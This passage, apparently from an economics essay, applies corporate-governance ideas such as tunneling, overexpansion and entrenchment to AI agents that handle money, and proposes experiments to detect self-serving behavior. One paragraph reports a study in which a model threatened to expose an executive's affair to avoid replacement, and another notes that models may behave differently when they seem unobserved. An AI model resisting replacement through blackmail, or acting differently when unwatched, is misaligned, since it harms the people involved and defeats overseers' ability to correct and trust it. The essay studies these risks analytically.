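An experimenter could distinguish diversion from incompetence by changing who benefits. Suppose an agent buys office supplies from two sellers with the same prices and quality. In half of the trials, it is told that its developer owns the first seller, and in the other half that its developer owns the second. An incompetent agent has no reason to switch sellers when the ownership changes, but an agent that diverts money to its developer should favor whichever seller the developer owns, as Korean share offerings followed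 the controlling family's interest.

### Which predictions carry over

The prediction that a wider wedge lowers firm value needs the most revision. A shareholder with secure control has weaker incentives when they hold less equity. But an agent's equity is always zero, and giving it more control doesn't change its objective. Delegating more should therefore reduce value only if that objective conflicts with the owner's interests or the agent is less able than the people it replaces. Companies could test whether delegating more lowers value by randomly giving the same agent wider discretion in some branches than in others. If the branches with more discretion did as well or better, even on decisions where the agent's training conflicts with profit, the prediction would be wrong for that agent.

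Tunneling requires a recipient who gains from the money. An agent with no account of its own and no use for money can't be that recipient, so the prediction applies only when a person or company gains through the agent. A developer that has no stake in a customer's account but keeps all of its own fee income gains the full value of each dollar moved from the account to its fees. It therefore has a stronger incentive to tunnel than any Korean family had, though it also has a reason to resist if customers can easily leave. It would count against the prediction if agents' purchases didn't change when the developer's financial interest did.

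A controller can overexpand without consuming, since resources help with most goals. A useful test would give an agent $100,000 for a job that needs $60,000 and let it return the rest. If agents regularly returned the money, even when they expected further work, Jensen's prediction would have little support. The vending simulations don't test this, because the models had instructions to accumulate cash. An agent trained mainly to avoid complaints might instead do too little, like the managers who preferred a quiet life.

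Entrenchment could happen in two ways. The first is that the agent resists removal. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models in a fictional company where they learned from emails that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had closed off other ways for the model to achieve its aims, and newer models have replaced those they tested, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a real company. The experiment does show that an agent with no equity and no salary can act to keep its position.

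An agent can also become entrenched without doing anything to bring it about. If a company dismisses the staff who used to manage its cash, replacing the agent becomes expensive, and the company may keep a mediocre one for years. Evidence that companies switch agents quickly after poor results would count against this kind of entrenchment, regardless of how agents behaved in laboratory tests.

### Training and fees in place of a stake

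An equity stake disciplines people because they want the money. Giving shares to an AI agent would achieve nothing unless its training had taught it to value them, and a developer who could teach it that could instead train it to value the owner's returns directly. An agent trained this way could, in principle, behave like an owner with 100 percent of the equity.

The weight that a model puts on its owner's dollars is hard to check because, unlike a founder's 13 percent, it is not recorded in a register. Researchers have to infer it from the model's behavior, which may change when the sums are larger or when it appears that nobody is testing the model.

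Fees can influence the company that operates the agent. If the operator takes 10 percent of the profits, the project formula gives it a multiplier of 9, the same as a controller with a tenth of the equity. But an operator paid a performance fee normally shares in gains and not in losses. Suppose a trade has an even chance of gaining $1 million or losing $1.2 million. The trade loses $100,000 on average before the fee, but the operator earns an average of $50,000. If the operator also bore 10 percent of any loss, it would lose $10,000 on average and should refuse the trade.

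Even that stake in losses corrects only the operator's incentives. It gives the operator a reason to look for faults in the agent's objective, but an operator that misses one will lose money along with the owner.
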